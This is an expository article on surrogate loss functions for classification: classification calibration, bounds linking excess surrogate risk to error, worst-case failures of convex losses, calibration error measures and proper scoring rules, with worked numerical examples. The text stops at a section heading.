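# Surrogate losses and the confidence they reward

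## The 0-1 loss and the losses that stand in for it

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. People mostly judge classifiers by how often they are right, but the algorithms that train them mostly optimise a surrogate loss, a smoother score that small adjustments to the classifier can improve. The number of errors depends only on which class the classifier names for each input, while a surrogate loss also depends on how strongly the classifier favours that class. Training on a surrogate loss therefore affects both what the classifier chooses and how strongly it favours its choice.

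### Scores, margins and the best possible classifier

Most of the theory concerns two classes. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), each input x has a label y, which is either +1 or -1. The classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) and answers +1 if the score is positive and -1 otherwise. The margin m = y f(x) is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero. A score of -3 has margin 3 if the label is -1, and margin -3 if the label is +1.

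The input does not always determine the label. For example, two patients with identical scans can have different diagnoses. The function η(x) (eta) describes this uncertainty by giving the conditional probability that the label is +1 given the input x. Where η(x) = 0.7, no rule that uses only x can be right more than 70% of the time on average.

The risk of a classifier is its probability of error on a fresh example from the same source. The rule with the lowest risk, the Bayes classifier, predicts +1 where η is above one half and -1 where η is below it. At a given input it errs with probability min(η, 1 - η), which Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the noise. The average of the noise over all inputs is the Bayes risk, the lowest risk any classifier can have. If η is 0.7 for half of the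 inputs and 0.95 for the rest, the Bayes risk is (0.3 + 0.05)/2 = 0.175. The Bayes classifier depends only on whether η is above or below one half, so a classifier can reach the lowest possible error rate even if its probability estimates are badly wrong.

### Why nobody trains on the error count

The 0-1 loss is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 when m > 0. Conventions differ for a score of exactly zero, which Bartlett and colleagues count as an error. The average loss over a set of examples is the error rate on that set, and the expected loss is the risk. The obvious way to train a classifier would be to pick the one with the fewest errors on the training examples.

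Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot minimize the 0-1 loss. It changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. But a tiny change to a linear classifier's parameters almost always leaves every training point on the same side of the boundary, so the error count stays the same. When a point does cross, the count jumps. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) describes the gradients as "zero everywhere they exist", which leaves gradient descent with no direction to follow.

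Instead of using gradients, one could search. A linear classifier, also called a halfspace in computer science, splits the input space with a flat boundary, and a finite set of points can be split this way in only finitely many ways. For N points in general position in D dimensions, the number of splits is 2[C(N-1, 0) + C(N-1, 1) + ... + C(N-1, D)] (Cover, 1965), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 150 points, this is about 1.1 million splits in 3 dimensions, which a computer can check, but more than 10^24 in 20 dimensions.

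Better search algorithms do not remove the difficulty in general. Efficient algorithms can find a flat boundary that separates the classes perfectly if one exists, but otherwise finding the boundary with the fewest errors is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for a huge family of problems that have resisted all attempts. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that approximation is hard too, even when a monomial, a very simple rule such as "feature 2 is present and feature 7 is absent", agrees with 99% of the examples. A monomial is itself a halfspace, so a halfspace that is 99% correct exists, but it is NP-hard to find one that is correct on even 51%, barely more than the 50% guaranteed by always answering with the more common label.

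This is a strong result, but it concerns the worst case, and Feldman and colleagues note that efficient methods can learn halfspaces when the label errors are random. It also applies only to algorithms that must return a halfspace. For algorithms free to return any classifier, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports no NP-hardness result, only hardness under cryptographic and average-case assumptions. Exact methods can also solve small problems. He and Little's algorithm takes time of order N^(D+1) for N points in D dimensions, and they report a worst case of 1.2 seconds for 150 points in 3 dimensions. They also report better test accuracy than the usual approximate methods on most of their datasets. Minimising the error count directly can therefore be worthwhile when the dimension is low, but the exponent rules it out for inputs with hundreds of features.

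Bartlett and colleagues point out that surrogates have a statistical benefit as well as a computational one. For some very rich families of classifiers, a low average surrogate loss on the training data provides a guarantee about the risk that a low training error rate does not.

The 0-1 loss depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how confident the score is. For an input with η = 0.7, a score of 0.01 gives the answer +1, which is wrong 30% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.3. A score of 5 gives the same answer and the same expected loss, even though it looks close to certain and a score of 0.01 barely leans towards +1.

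### Three surrogates

The usual replacements are functions of the margin alone. Three of them recur throughout the subject:

- exponential loss, exp(-m), which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises;
- logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(-m)), the loss of logistic regression and, in its many-class form, of most neural-network classifiers;
- squared error, (1 - m)^2, the loss of least-squares classification.

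The more familiar form of squared error is (y - f)^2. Since y is +1 or -1, y - f equals y(1 - yf), and its square is (1 - yf)^2. Support vector machines use a fourth surrogate, the hinge loss max(0, 1 - m).

| Loss | m = -3 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 20.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Squared | 16 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

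On the left of the table, the three losses grow at different rates as a mistake becomes more confident. When the margin moves from -3 to -4, the exponential loss rises from 20.1 to 54.6 and squared error from 16 to 25, but the logistic loss rises only from 3.05 to 4.02. For large negative margins, the logistic loss increases by about one for each unit the margin falls. A single mislabelled example can therefore dominate an average of exponential losses much more easily than an average of logistic losses.

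For positive margins, exponential and logistic loss are nearly identical and keep falling towards zero without reaching it, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little more. Squared error is zero at m = 1 and rises again after that, so it penalizes correct answers with margins above 1. A correct answer with margin 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a wrong answer with margin -1. Hastie et al. (2009), in *Boosting and Additive Trees*, call squared error generally a poor choice for classification. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) also lists the quadratic penalty on extreme values as a major drawback, but still builds on squared error because it is closest to the 0-1 loss for margins between 0 and 1. At m = 0.5, squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.47 for the logistic loss and 0.61 for the exponential.

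Definitions of a surrogate vary, and these three losses do not all satisfy the same one. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) requires that a margin-based loss never increase with the margin and never fall below the 0-1 loss. The second condition is useful because it makes the average surrogate loss an upper bound on the error rate. Squared error fails the first condition. The logistic loss as written fails the second, since it is 0.69 at m = 0, where the 0-1 loss is 1. Dividing by ln 2 fixes this, so Bartlett and colleagues plot a rescaled curve. Rescaling does not change which classifier has the lowest loss.

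Hastie et al. write the logistic loss as log(1 + exp(-2yf)), with a 2 that most other authors leave out, so the same probability corresponds to a score half as large as in the usual form. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) tabulates its losses as functions of minus the margin, so the exponential loss appears there as exp(t).

All three surrogates have useful slopes, and all three are convex, meaning that the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average loss is also convex in those parameters, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the lowest. In 2006, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since come back, and their scores are not linear in their parameters,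 so they lack this guarantee, but the surrogates' slopes are still useful for training them.

A surrogate loss also need not be convex. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from people's choices between language models' answers, replaces the step in the 0-1 loss with a smooth S-shaped curve whose steepness changes during training. It avoids the logistic loss because that would lead back to the standard estimator, which the paper argues goes wrong when people's preferences differ. As the curve sharpens towards the true step, its slope away from zero flattens out and the original problem with the 0-1 loss returns.

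The example with η = 0.7 shows what the surrogates add. The expected loss of a score f is 0.7 times the loss at margin f plus 0.3 times the loss at margin -f. For the scores 0.01 and 5 this gives:

| Loss | Score 0.01 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 44.5 |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| Squared | 0.99 | 22.0 |

Every surrogate loss is higher for the score of 5, by a factor of about 2 for the logistic loss and about 45 for the exponential. The answer is the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from overstated confidence.

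### Confidence and the calibrated model

A link function converts a raw score f into a probability. For the logistic loss, the natural link is p = 1/(1 + exp(-f)), where p is the model's probability for the label +1. Confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer, so here it is the larger of p and 1 - p. The score of 0.01 gives a confidence of 0.50, and the score of 5 gives 0.99. With many classes, a network's confidence is usually the largest of its output probabilities. A language model can also state its confidence in words, which may not match the confidence computed from its output probabilities.

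A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence q, a fraction q are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If η is 0.7 for every input, a model with a logistic score of 0.85 has a confidence of 0.70 and is calibrated. The score of 5 gives a confidence of 0.99, which is 0.29 too high, and the score of 0.01 gives 0.50, which is 0.20 too low. All three models make the same errors.

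Real models rarely repeat a confidence exactly, so measuring calibration takes some grouping. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (number in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin - average confidence in bin|

In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) works through nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads. The predictions are sorted into five bins of width 0.2, and the two lowest bins are empty. The results for the other three are as follows.

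| Bin | Confidences (wrong answers marked ×) | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51×, 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63×, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92× | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2, 4 and 3 and dividing by 9 gives an ECE of 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident because it got one of three answers wrong.

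The ECE depends a good deal on the bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same nine predictions have an ECE of 0.176, which rises to 0.236 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 counts in the bin above instead of the one below. Larger samples are steadier, but Pavlovic lists sensitivity to binning among the most frequent complaints about the measure. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) still uses the binned definition.

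A low ECE also does not imply a good classifier. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero, even though it cannot distinguish the cats from the other pictures. Calibration and accuracy need to be measured separately, and some researchers report the Brier score or log loss beside the ECE because those scores respond to both.

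So far every label has been a hard target, a single class treated as correct. A soft target can lie between 0 and 1. If seven of ten annotators see a cat in a blurred picture, a majority vote gives a hard target of 1, while the share of votes gives a soft target of 0.7.

The word "calibrated" has a second use. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, at every input where η is not one half, the score that minimises the expected loss has the sign of the more probable class. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári shorten this to "calibrated". The property belongs to the loss and concerns only the sign of the best score. It does not guarantee that the predictions to which a trained model assigns probability 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Exponential and logistic loss are both classification-calibrated, yet Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network trained on the many-class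 logistic loss was far more confident than it was accurate.

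## When minimising a surrogate also minimises errors

Training on a surrogate is worthwhile only if a low surrogate loss leads to few errors. Exponential loss, logistic loss and squared error all come with a numerical guarantee of this, but the guarantee assumes that the model can give each input the score that suits it best. Linear classifiers cannot do this, and on some data sets the linear classifier with the lowest surrogate loss has a very high error rate.

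### A condition on the slope at zero

Write φ(m) for a surrogate loss at margin m. At a given input, a score f has the expected loss

C(f) = η φ(f) + (1 - η) φ(-f).

Bartlett and colleagues define H(η) as the lowest value of C over all scores, and H⁻(η) as its lowest value over scores with the wrong sign, meaning zero or below if η is above one half, and zero or above if η is below one half. The loss φ is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is strictly above H(η) at every η except one half. The definition compares lowest values instead of best scores because a best score may not exist. For example, when η = 1, the exponential loss keeps falling as the score grows. A score of zero counts as wrong, so a loss is not classification-calibrated if zero is its best score at some η other than one half.

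Bartlett and colleagues prove a much quicker test for convex losses, which is that a convex φ is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and φ'(0) is negative. The slope of C at a score of zero is (2η - 1)φ'(0). If η is above one half and φ'(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so a small positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Because C is convex, no negative score has a lower expected loss than zero does. H⁻(η) therefore equals φ(0), and H(η) is lower. If φ'(0) were zero, a score of zero would be optimal for every η, and if φ'(0) were positive, the best scores would have the wrong sign.

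All three surrogates pass:

| Loss | Slope at m = 0 | H at η = 0.7 | H⁻ at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | -1 | 0.917 | 1 |
| Logistic | -1/2 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| Squared | -2 | 0.84 | 1 |

Squared error passes the test even though it rises for margins above 1, because the test depends only on the slope at zero. The hinge loss also passes, because its kink is at m = 1, not at zero.

Minimising a loss with a kink at zero does not guarantee the fewest errors, even if the loss otherwise looks sensible. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(-2m) for margins up to zero and exp(-m) above zero. It is strictly convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from -2 to -1 at zero. Suppose η = 0.6 and the score rises from zero by a small amount s. The expected loss falls by about 0.6s because of the positive labels and rises by about 0.4 × 2s = 0.8s because of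 the negative ones, so it rises overall. Lowering the score raises the expected loss even more, so the best score is exactly zero. The same is true for every η between 1/3 and 2/3. On all those inputs, training pulls the score towards zero, which does not indicate which class is more probable.

The slope test covers only convex losses. Non-convex losses have to be checked directly against the definition, and some satisfy it, such as the S-shaped loss 1 - tanh(km) with k positive.

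Earlier results covered narrower families of losses. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, studied how closely a classifier trained on a convex loss can approach the Bayes error rate, and related excess surrogate risk to excess error for several losses. Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem simplifies and extends his work. More recently, Fiedler (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, uses this condition to justify the hinge loss in problems such as diagnosis from biomarkers known only through repeated measurements.

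A surrogate that is calibrated for one target may not be calibrated for another. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, cite earlier work showing that several widely used surrogates are not calibrated for the 0-1 loss when there are more than two classes. Calibration can also fail with two classes if the target is stricter. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, count an answer as wrong if a small change to the input could flip it. For linear models with weights of length 1, this means that any margin up to some threshold γ counts as an error. When η is close to one half, convex losses favour scores near zero, which always count as errors under this target. No convex loss is calibrated for this target on linear models unless the data satisfy a further condition that keeps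 η away from one half.

### From excess surrogate risk to excess error

The excess error of a classifier is its error rate minus the Bayes risk, and its excess surrogate risk is its expected surrogate loss minus the lowest value any function can achieve. Considering one input at a time gives a bound linking the two.

When a classifier predicts the less probable class for an input, its probability of error there exceeds the Bayes classifier's by θ = |2η - 1|, which is 0.4 for η = 0.7. The excess error is therefore the average over all inputs of a quantity that equals θ where the classifier's score has the wrong sign and zero elsewhere.

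A wrong sign also has a minimum price in surrogate loss, namely H⁻(η) - H(η). For a convex calibrated loss this price is

ψ(θ) = φ(0) - H((1 + θ)/2).

The excess surrogate risk is at least the average of ψ(θ) over the inputs with the wrong sign, counting zero elsewhere. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality says that this average is at least ψ of the average θ. The result is

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

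If a loss is not convex, H⁻ - H may not be convex either, so Bartlett and colleagues take ψ to be the largest convex function that lies below H⁻ - H.

| Loss | H(η) | ψ(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 4η(1 - η) | θ² |
| Exponential | 2√(η(1 - η)) | 1 - √(1 - θ²) |
| Logistic | -η ln η - (1 - η) ln(1 - η) | ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 - θ) ln(1 - θ)] |
| Hinge | 2 min(η, 1 - η) | θ |

Bartlett and colleagues derive the exponential and hinge transforms, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's earlier paper, *Large margin classifiers*, lists the one for squared error. The logistic transform follows from the best logistic score, ln(η/(1 - η)), which Ko, Suh and Huo (2023) give in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*. Substituting this score into C gives the entropy of η, and subtracting that entropy from ln 2 gives the transform, which is at least θ²/2.

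For every calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is positive whenever θ is positive. So if the excess surrogate risk of a sequence of classifiers shrinks to zero, their excess error does too, whatever the distribution of the data. Bartlett and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a loss is not calibrated, this guarantee fails for some distribution.

### What an excess of 0.02 guarantees

If training brings the excess surrogate risk down to 0.02, the excess error is at most √0.02, or about 0.14, for squared error and √(1 - 0.98²), or about 0.20, for exponential loss. Solving the logistic equation numerically also gives about 0.20, the same as the simpler bound θ²/2 gives. These guarantees are weak. With exponential or logistic loss, a classifier could still have an error rate of about 0.30 when the Bayes risk is 0.10.

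The bounds cannot be improved without assumptions about the data. If η = 0.6 at every input, a classifier whose scores all lie just below zero predicts -1 everywhere and errs 60% of the time instead of 40%, an excess of 0.20. Its excess exponential risk is only 1 - √0.96 = 0.0202, because its scores are barely below zero and the best scores are not far above it.

The square root comes from the curvature of the loss at zero. For a small θ, approximating φ by a parabola gives

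ψ(θ) ≈ θ² φ'(0)² / (2 φ''(0)),

which is θ²/2 for the exponential and logistic losses and θ² for squared error. Halving the guaranteed excess error therefore requires an excess surrogate risk about four times smaller. The hinge loss is straight at zero, so its transform is linear, and an excess hinge risk of 0.02 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.02.

Comparing these figures across losses is risky because the losses have different scales. Halving squared error doesn't change how it ranks classifiers, but its transform becomes θ²/2, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 guarantees only that the excess error is at most 0.20, as with the other two losses. Dividing the logistic loss by ln 2 lowers its bound from 0.20 to about 0.17. An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 may also be much easier to reach with one loss than with another. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014) similarly complain in *Binary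 Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* that the inequality does not show how the choice of loss affects the excess surrogate risk that training actually reaches, or how long the optimisation takes.

They study this trade-off with a smoothed hinge loss, (1/γ) ln(1 + exp(γ(1 - m))), which approaches the ordinary hinge as γ grows. A smaller γ makes the loss smoother, which speeds up optimisation and can improve the guarantees for a finite sample. But it also weakens the link to the error rate, because their lower bound on the transform, θ - (1/γ) ln(1/θ), falls as γ decreases. Neither a very small nor a very large γ is best in general, and the transform alone is a poor reason to prefer one surrogate to another.

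The bounds improve when few inputs are close calls. Suppose η is never strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, so that θ is at least 0.4 everywhere. Since ψ(θ)/θ increases with θ, the excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(0.4)/0.4 times the excess error. An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 then limits the excess error to 0.05 for squared error and to about 0.10 for the exponential and logistic losses. Bartlett and colleagues prove a more general version that lets η come close to one half, but only rarely. The person training the classifier need not know how rare close calls are to get this improvement.

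### Ten points and two classifiers

The theorem measures excess risk relative to the best of all functions. In practice, training searches a limited class of models, and all the classifiers in that class may be far from that ideal.

On ten training points, classifier A has nine margins of 2 and one of -3, while classifier B has eight margins of 2 and two of -0.1. Their total losses are as follows.

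| Classifier | Errors | Logistic | Exponential | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.19 | 21.3 | 25.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.50 | 3.3 | 10.4 |

A makes one error and B makes two, but B has a lower loss under every surrogate. A's single error accounts for 3.05 of its logistic loss of 4.19 and for 20.1 of its exponential loss of 21.3. B's two errors are so slight that they add little more loss than scores of zero would. The hinge loss is also lower for B, at 2.2 compared with 4 for A.

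This does not contradict the theorem, which bounds each classifier's error rate but does not guarantee that the one with the lower surrogate loss makes fewer errors. If each input determines its label, the best function classifies all ten points correctly with a surrogate loss at or near zero, and both classifiers have losses far above that. A's average logistic loss of 0.42 limits its error rate to about 0.84, and B's loss of 0.25 limits its rate to about 0.68. The actual rates of 0.1 and 0.2 are well within those limits.

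If the model could represent any function, training would go past both A and B and end with no errors. If A and B were the only two models available, training would produce B, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Bartlett and colleagues make the same distinction by splitting the excess surrogate risk into two parts. The first is the gap between the trained classifier and the best model in its class, which more data and better optimisation can reduce. The second is the gap between that model and the best of all functions, which only a richer class can reduce.

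### How badly a linear predictor can do

With linear predictors, the second part can be large enough to make the guarantee useless. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows this with points on a line. In a version with 100 points, 45 are at x = 0.05 with label +1 and 45 are at x = -0.05 with label -1. The other ten are farther from zero and have the opposite labels, with five at x = -1 labelled +1 and five at x = 1 labelled -1. The rule that predicts +1 to the right of zero and -1 to the left makes ten errors.

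By symmetry, the surrogate has a minimiser of the form f(x) = wx, and its average loss is

0.1 φ(-w) + 0.9 φ(0.05w).

At w = 0 the slope of this expression is (-0.1 + 0.045)φ'(0) = -0.055 φ'(0). For any convex calibrated loss φ'(0) is negative, so the slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative w. For squared error, the minimum is at about w = -0.54. The resulting classifier predicts -1 to the right of zero and misclassifies 90 of the 100 points. The ten distant points determine the sign of w because a change in w moves their scores twenty times as far as it moves the scores of the other 90.

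For any ν above zero, there are data on which some linear predictor errs on at most a fraction ν of the points, while the minimiser of the surrogate errs on a fraction as close to 1 as one likes. This holds for every convex loss.

Reversing the answers of a two-class classifier that is wrong 90% of the time would fix it, but the same paper gives a second construction where reversal doesn't help. Put 88 points at x = 0.1 with label +1, ten at x = -0.1 with label -1, and two at x = -1 with label +1. Splitting at zero gives two errors. The hinge loss is lowest for the constant score 1, which has an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.22 for f(x) = 10x, the natural score for that split. Because of the two distant positives, the trained classifier predicts +1 everywhere and misses all ten negatives.

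Ben-David and colleagues then consider a good linear predictor that separates most points with a margin. They assume that all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and that some predictor with a weight vector of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the points. The points with this margin lie at least 1/B from the boundary. The minimiser of the hinge loss then errs on a share of at most (B + 1)ν of the points. This follows because the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and the good predictor's hinge loss is at most B + 1 on each point that lacks the margin. For B = 10 and ν = 0.02, the bound is 22%, and the hinge classifier in the example errs on 10%.

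No convex loss can do much better in the worst case. For each one there are data on which its minimiser errs on at least (B + 1)ν/2 of the points, up to a ceiling of one half, so the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best possible. Some losses do much worse when B is large:

- for the hinge and logistic losses, the worst-case error grows in proportion to B;
- for squared error and the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 - m)², it grows at least with B²;
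- for exponential loss, it grows exponentially in B.

This ranking matches how steeply each loss rises for confident mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the hinge loss is the best choice for classification, but their evidence is narrower than that. Their lower bound for the squared hinge loss is ν(B - 1)²/128, up to a ceiling of 1/8, and it exceeds the hinge loss's upper bound only when B is above about 130. For such B, the margin is less than 1% of the distance from the origin to the farthest allowed input, and ν must be below about 0.1% for the lower bound to stay under its ceiling. The results also concern the worst data an adversary could choose, so they do not show that squared error or exponential loss does worse than the hinge loss on typical data.

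Neural networks can represent far more functions than linear predictors, so the theorem's premise is more reasonable for them, but approaching the lowest possible error can take a lot of data. Ko and colleagues analyse networks that minimise the logistic loss when η belongs locally to a broad class of functions. The excess error shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/6) for n examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and at a rate approaching n^(-1/3) when close calls are rare. They prove that no method can do substantially better over the same class of problems. Halving the excess error takes 64 times as much data at a rate of n^(-1/6) and eight times as much at n^(-1/3). The analysis assumes that training finds the network with the lowest average loss, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

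### Bounds for the model class in use

A calibrated surrogate leads to the lowest target risk within a restricted class if a single model in the class can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected loss at every input at once. The class of all functions meets this condition, but smaller classes may not. Bao and colleagues originally stated the result without the condition, then withdrew it in a corrigendum after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample.

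Mehryar Mohri, Yutao Zhong and co-authors have built this condition into a different kind of guarantee, called an H-consistency bound, where H now stands for the class of models (the hypothesis set) and not for the lowest expected loss. The bound compares a trained model h with the best model in its own class:

error(h) - best error in H + M ≤ Γ(surrogate(h) - best surrogate in H + M_φ).

Here error(h) and surrogate(h) are expected losses, and Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss and the class. M and M_φ are the minimisability gaps for the 0-1 loss and the surrogate, respectively. Each gap is the lowest expected loss of any single model in the class, minus the average loss if one could pick the best model in the class separately for each input. A gap of zero means that a single model can do as well as picking separately for each input.

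The function Γ can depend on practical limits of the class. Suppose all scores must lie between -s and s, with s below 1. At an input with η above one half, the best allowed score for the hinge loss is s, and its expected loss is 1 - sθ. A score with the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least 1, so its excess loss is at least sθ, instead of at least θ without the limit. If s is 0.1, the same excess hinge loss permits ten times as much excess error. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a limit, because it allows every score.

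An H-consistency bound gives no useful limit on the error of the linear predictor that misclassified 90 of 100 points. That predictor minimises squared error within its class, so its excess over the best model in H is zero. But each input in the example determines its label, and an unrestricted linear function can take any desired value at any single point. The patchwork therefore has zero loss, and M_φ is the predictor's whole average squared error of 0.97. The right-hand side is √0.97, or 0.985. On the left, the excess error of 0.9 - 0.1 plus an M of 0.1 gives 0.9, so the inequality holds.

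The bound therefore answers Ben-David and colleagues only when the minimisability gaps are small. In that case, a model whose surrogate loss is close to the best in its class also has an error rate close to the best in that class. The failures they describe remain possible when the surrogate's gap is large. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* extends this type of guarantee to performance measures other than the error rate, with surrogates designed for each measure.

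When the surrogate loss itself is low, not just its excess over the best model, a simpler bound applies without any assumption about the class. The logistic loss divided by ln 2 is never below the 0-1 loss, so a classifier with an expected logistic loss of 0.02 on fresh examples has an error rate of at most 0.029. This is much stronger than the 0.20 that follows from an excess of 0.02, but a loss this low is possible only when the labels are nearly certain. If η is 0.7 everywhere, no classifier can have an expected logistic loss below 0.61, so the simple bound is no lower than 0.88.

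## How a loss rewards honest or exaggerated confidence

Classification calibration concerns only the sign of the best score, but the size matters when someone wants to read the score as a probability. With exponential loss, logistic loss and squared error, η can be calculated exactly from the best score, whereas with hinge loss the best score gives only the more probable class. The first three losses also differ in how heavily they penalize errors in estimating η. Exponential and logistic loss penalize overconfidence far more than underconfidence.

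### The best score at a given η

The best score minimises the expected loss C(f) = η φ(f) + (1 - η) φ(-f). All three surrogates are convex, so the slope of C is zero at the best score.

- For exponential loss the slope is -η exp(-f) + (1 - η) exp(f). It is zero when exp(2f) = η/(1 - η), so the best score is ½ ln(η/(1 - η)).
- For logistic loss the slope is 1/(1 + exp(-f)) - η, and the best score is ln(η/(1 - η)).
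- For squared error the slope is 2(f - (2η - 1)), and the best score is 2η - 1.

The log-odds of the label +1, ln(η/(1 - η)), are zero at η = 0.5 and grow without limit as η approaches 1, so the best scores for exponential and logistic loss do too. The best score for squared error stays between -1 and 1.

The hinge loss, by contrast, has the same best score whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. For scores f between -1 and 1, its expected value is 1 - (2η - 1)f. If η is above one half, the expected loss falls as f rises to 1. Beyond 1, the loss on positive labels stays at zero while the loss on negative labels keeps growing, so the best score is 1.

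| η | Exponential | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |

Anyone who only wants the class loses nothing by this, but no formula can recover η from the last column.

### From a score back to a probability

Solving each best-score formula for η gives the link function for that loss. Writing q for the model's probability of the label +1, the links are:

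- exponential: q = 1/(1 + exp(-2f));
- logistic: q = 1/(1 + exp(-f));
- squared: q = (1 + f)/2.

The same raw score therefore stands for different probabilities under different losses. A score of 1 means a probability of 0.88 after training on exponential loss, 0.73 after logistic loss and 1 after squared error. Using the wrong link distorts the probability. For example, when η = 0.99, the best score under exponential loss is 2.30, which the logistic link converts to 0.91. The extra factor of 2 in Hastie et al.'s version of the logistic loss avoids this problem by giving it the same best score and link as exponential loss.

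The link for squared error can give probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. If a trained model produces a score of 1.4, for example, the link converts it to a probability of 1.2. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) note this in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* and suggest pairing squared error with a link such as the logistic one, which always stays within that range.

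A link recovers η only from the best score. It still turns a badly trained model's score into a number that looks like a probability.

The links let us write each loss in terms of q. Logistic loss becomes log loss, which is -ln q when the label is +1 and -ln(1 - q) when it is -1. Squared error becomes four times the Brier score, which is (1 - q)² for a label of +1 and q² for a label of -1. For exponential loss, Buja and colleagues derived √((1 - q)/q) for a positive label and √(q/(1 - q)) for a negative one, and named the result boosting loss. Each loss now penalizes a stated probability, so we can ask whether stating the true probability minimizes its expected value.

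### Proper scoring rules

A loss for stated probabilities is a proper scoring rule if, for every η, reporting q = η gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Much of the literature uses scores to be maximised, so reporting q = η must give the highest expected score instead. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, traces the definition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy on forecasting.

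The proof for the Brier score is one line of algebra. Multiplying out the expected score shows that

η(1 - q)² + (1 - η)q² = (q - η)² + η(1 - η).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only at q = η.

For log loss, subtract the expected loss of the honest report from that of the report q. The difference is

η ln(η/q) + (1 - η) ln((1 - η)/(1 - q)).

Since ln x ≤ x - 1, with equality only at x = 1, the first term is at least η - q and the second is at least (1 - η) - (1 - q) = q - η. These lower bounds add up to zero, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero only when q = η.

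The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is 2(q - η) for the Brier score, (q - η)/(q(1 - q)) for log loss and (q - η)/(2(q(1 - q))^(3/2)) for exponential loss. Each derivative is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it, so all three expected losses are lowest when the reported probability q equals the true probability η.

The 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half the reported probability falls. When the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 minimizes the expected loss, but so does reporting 0.99. Buja and colleagues stress that properness is a stronger requirement than getting the class right. The hinge loss is not proper, even though minimizing its expected value gives the right class.

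The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise in which two people predict a long series of independent events that all have the same probability. One person knows the probability and the other has it wrong. Any strictly proper rule will give the first person a better average score in the long run, but over only a few events the second may score better by chance.

### Absolute error pays for exaggeration

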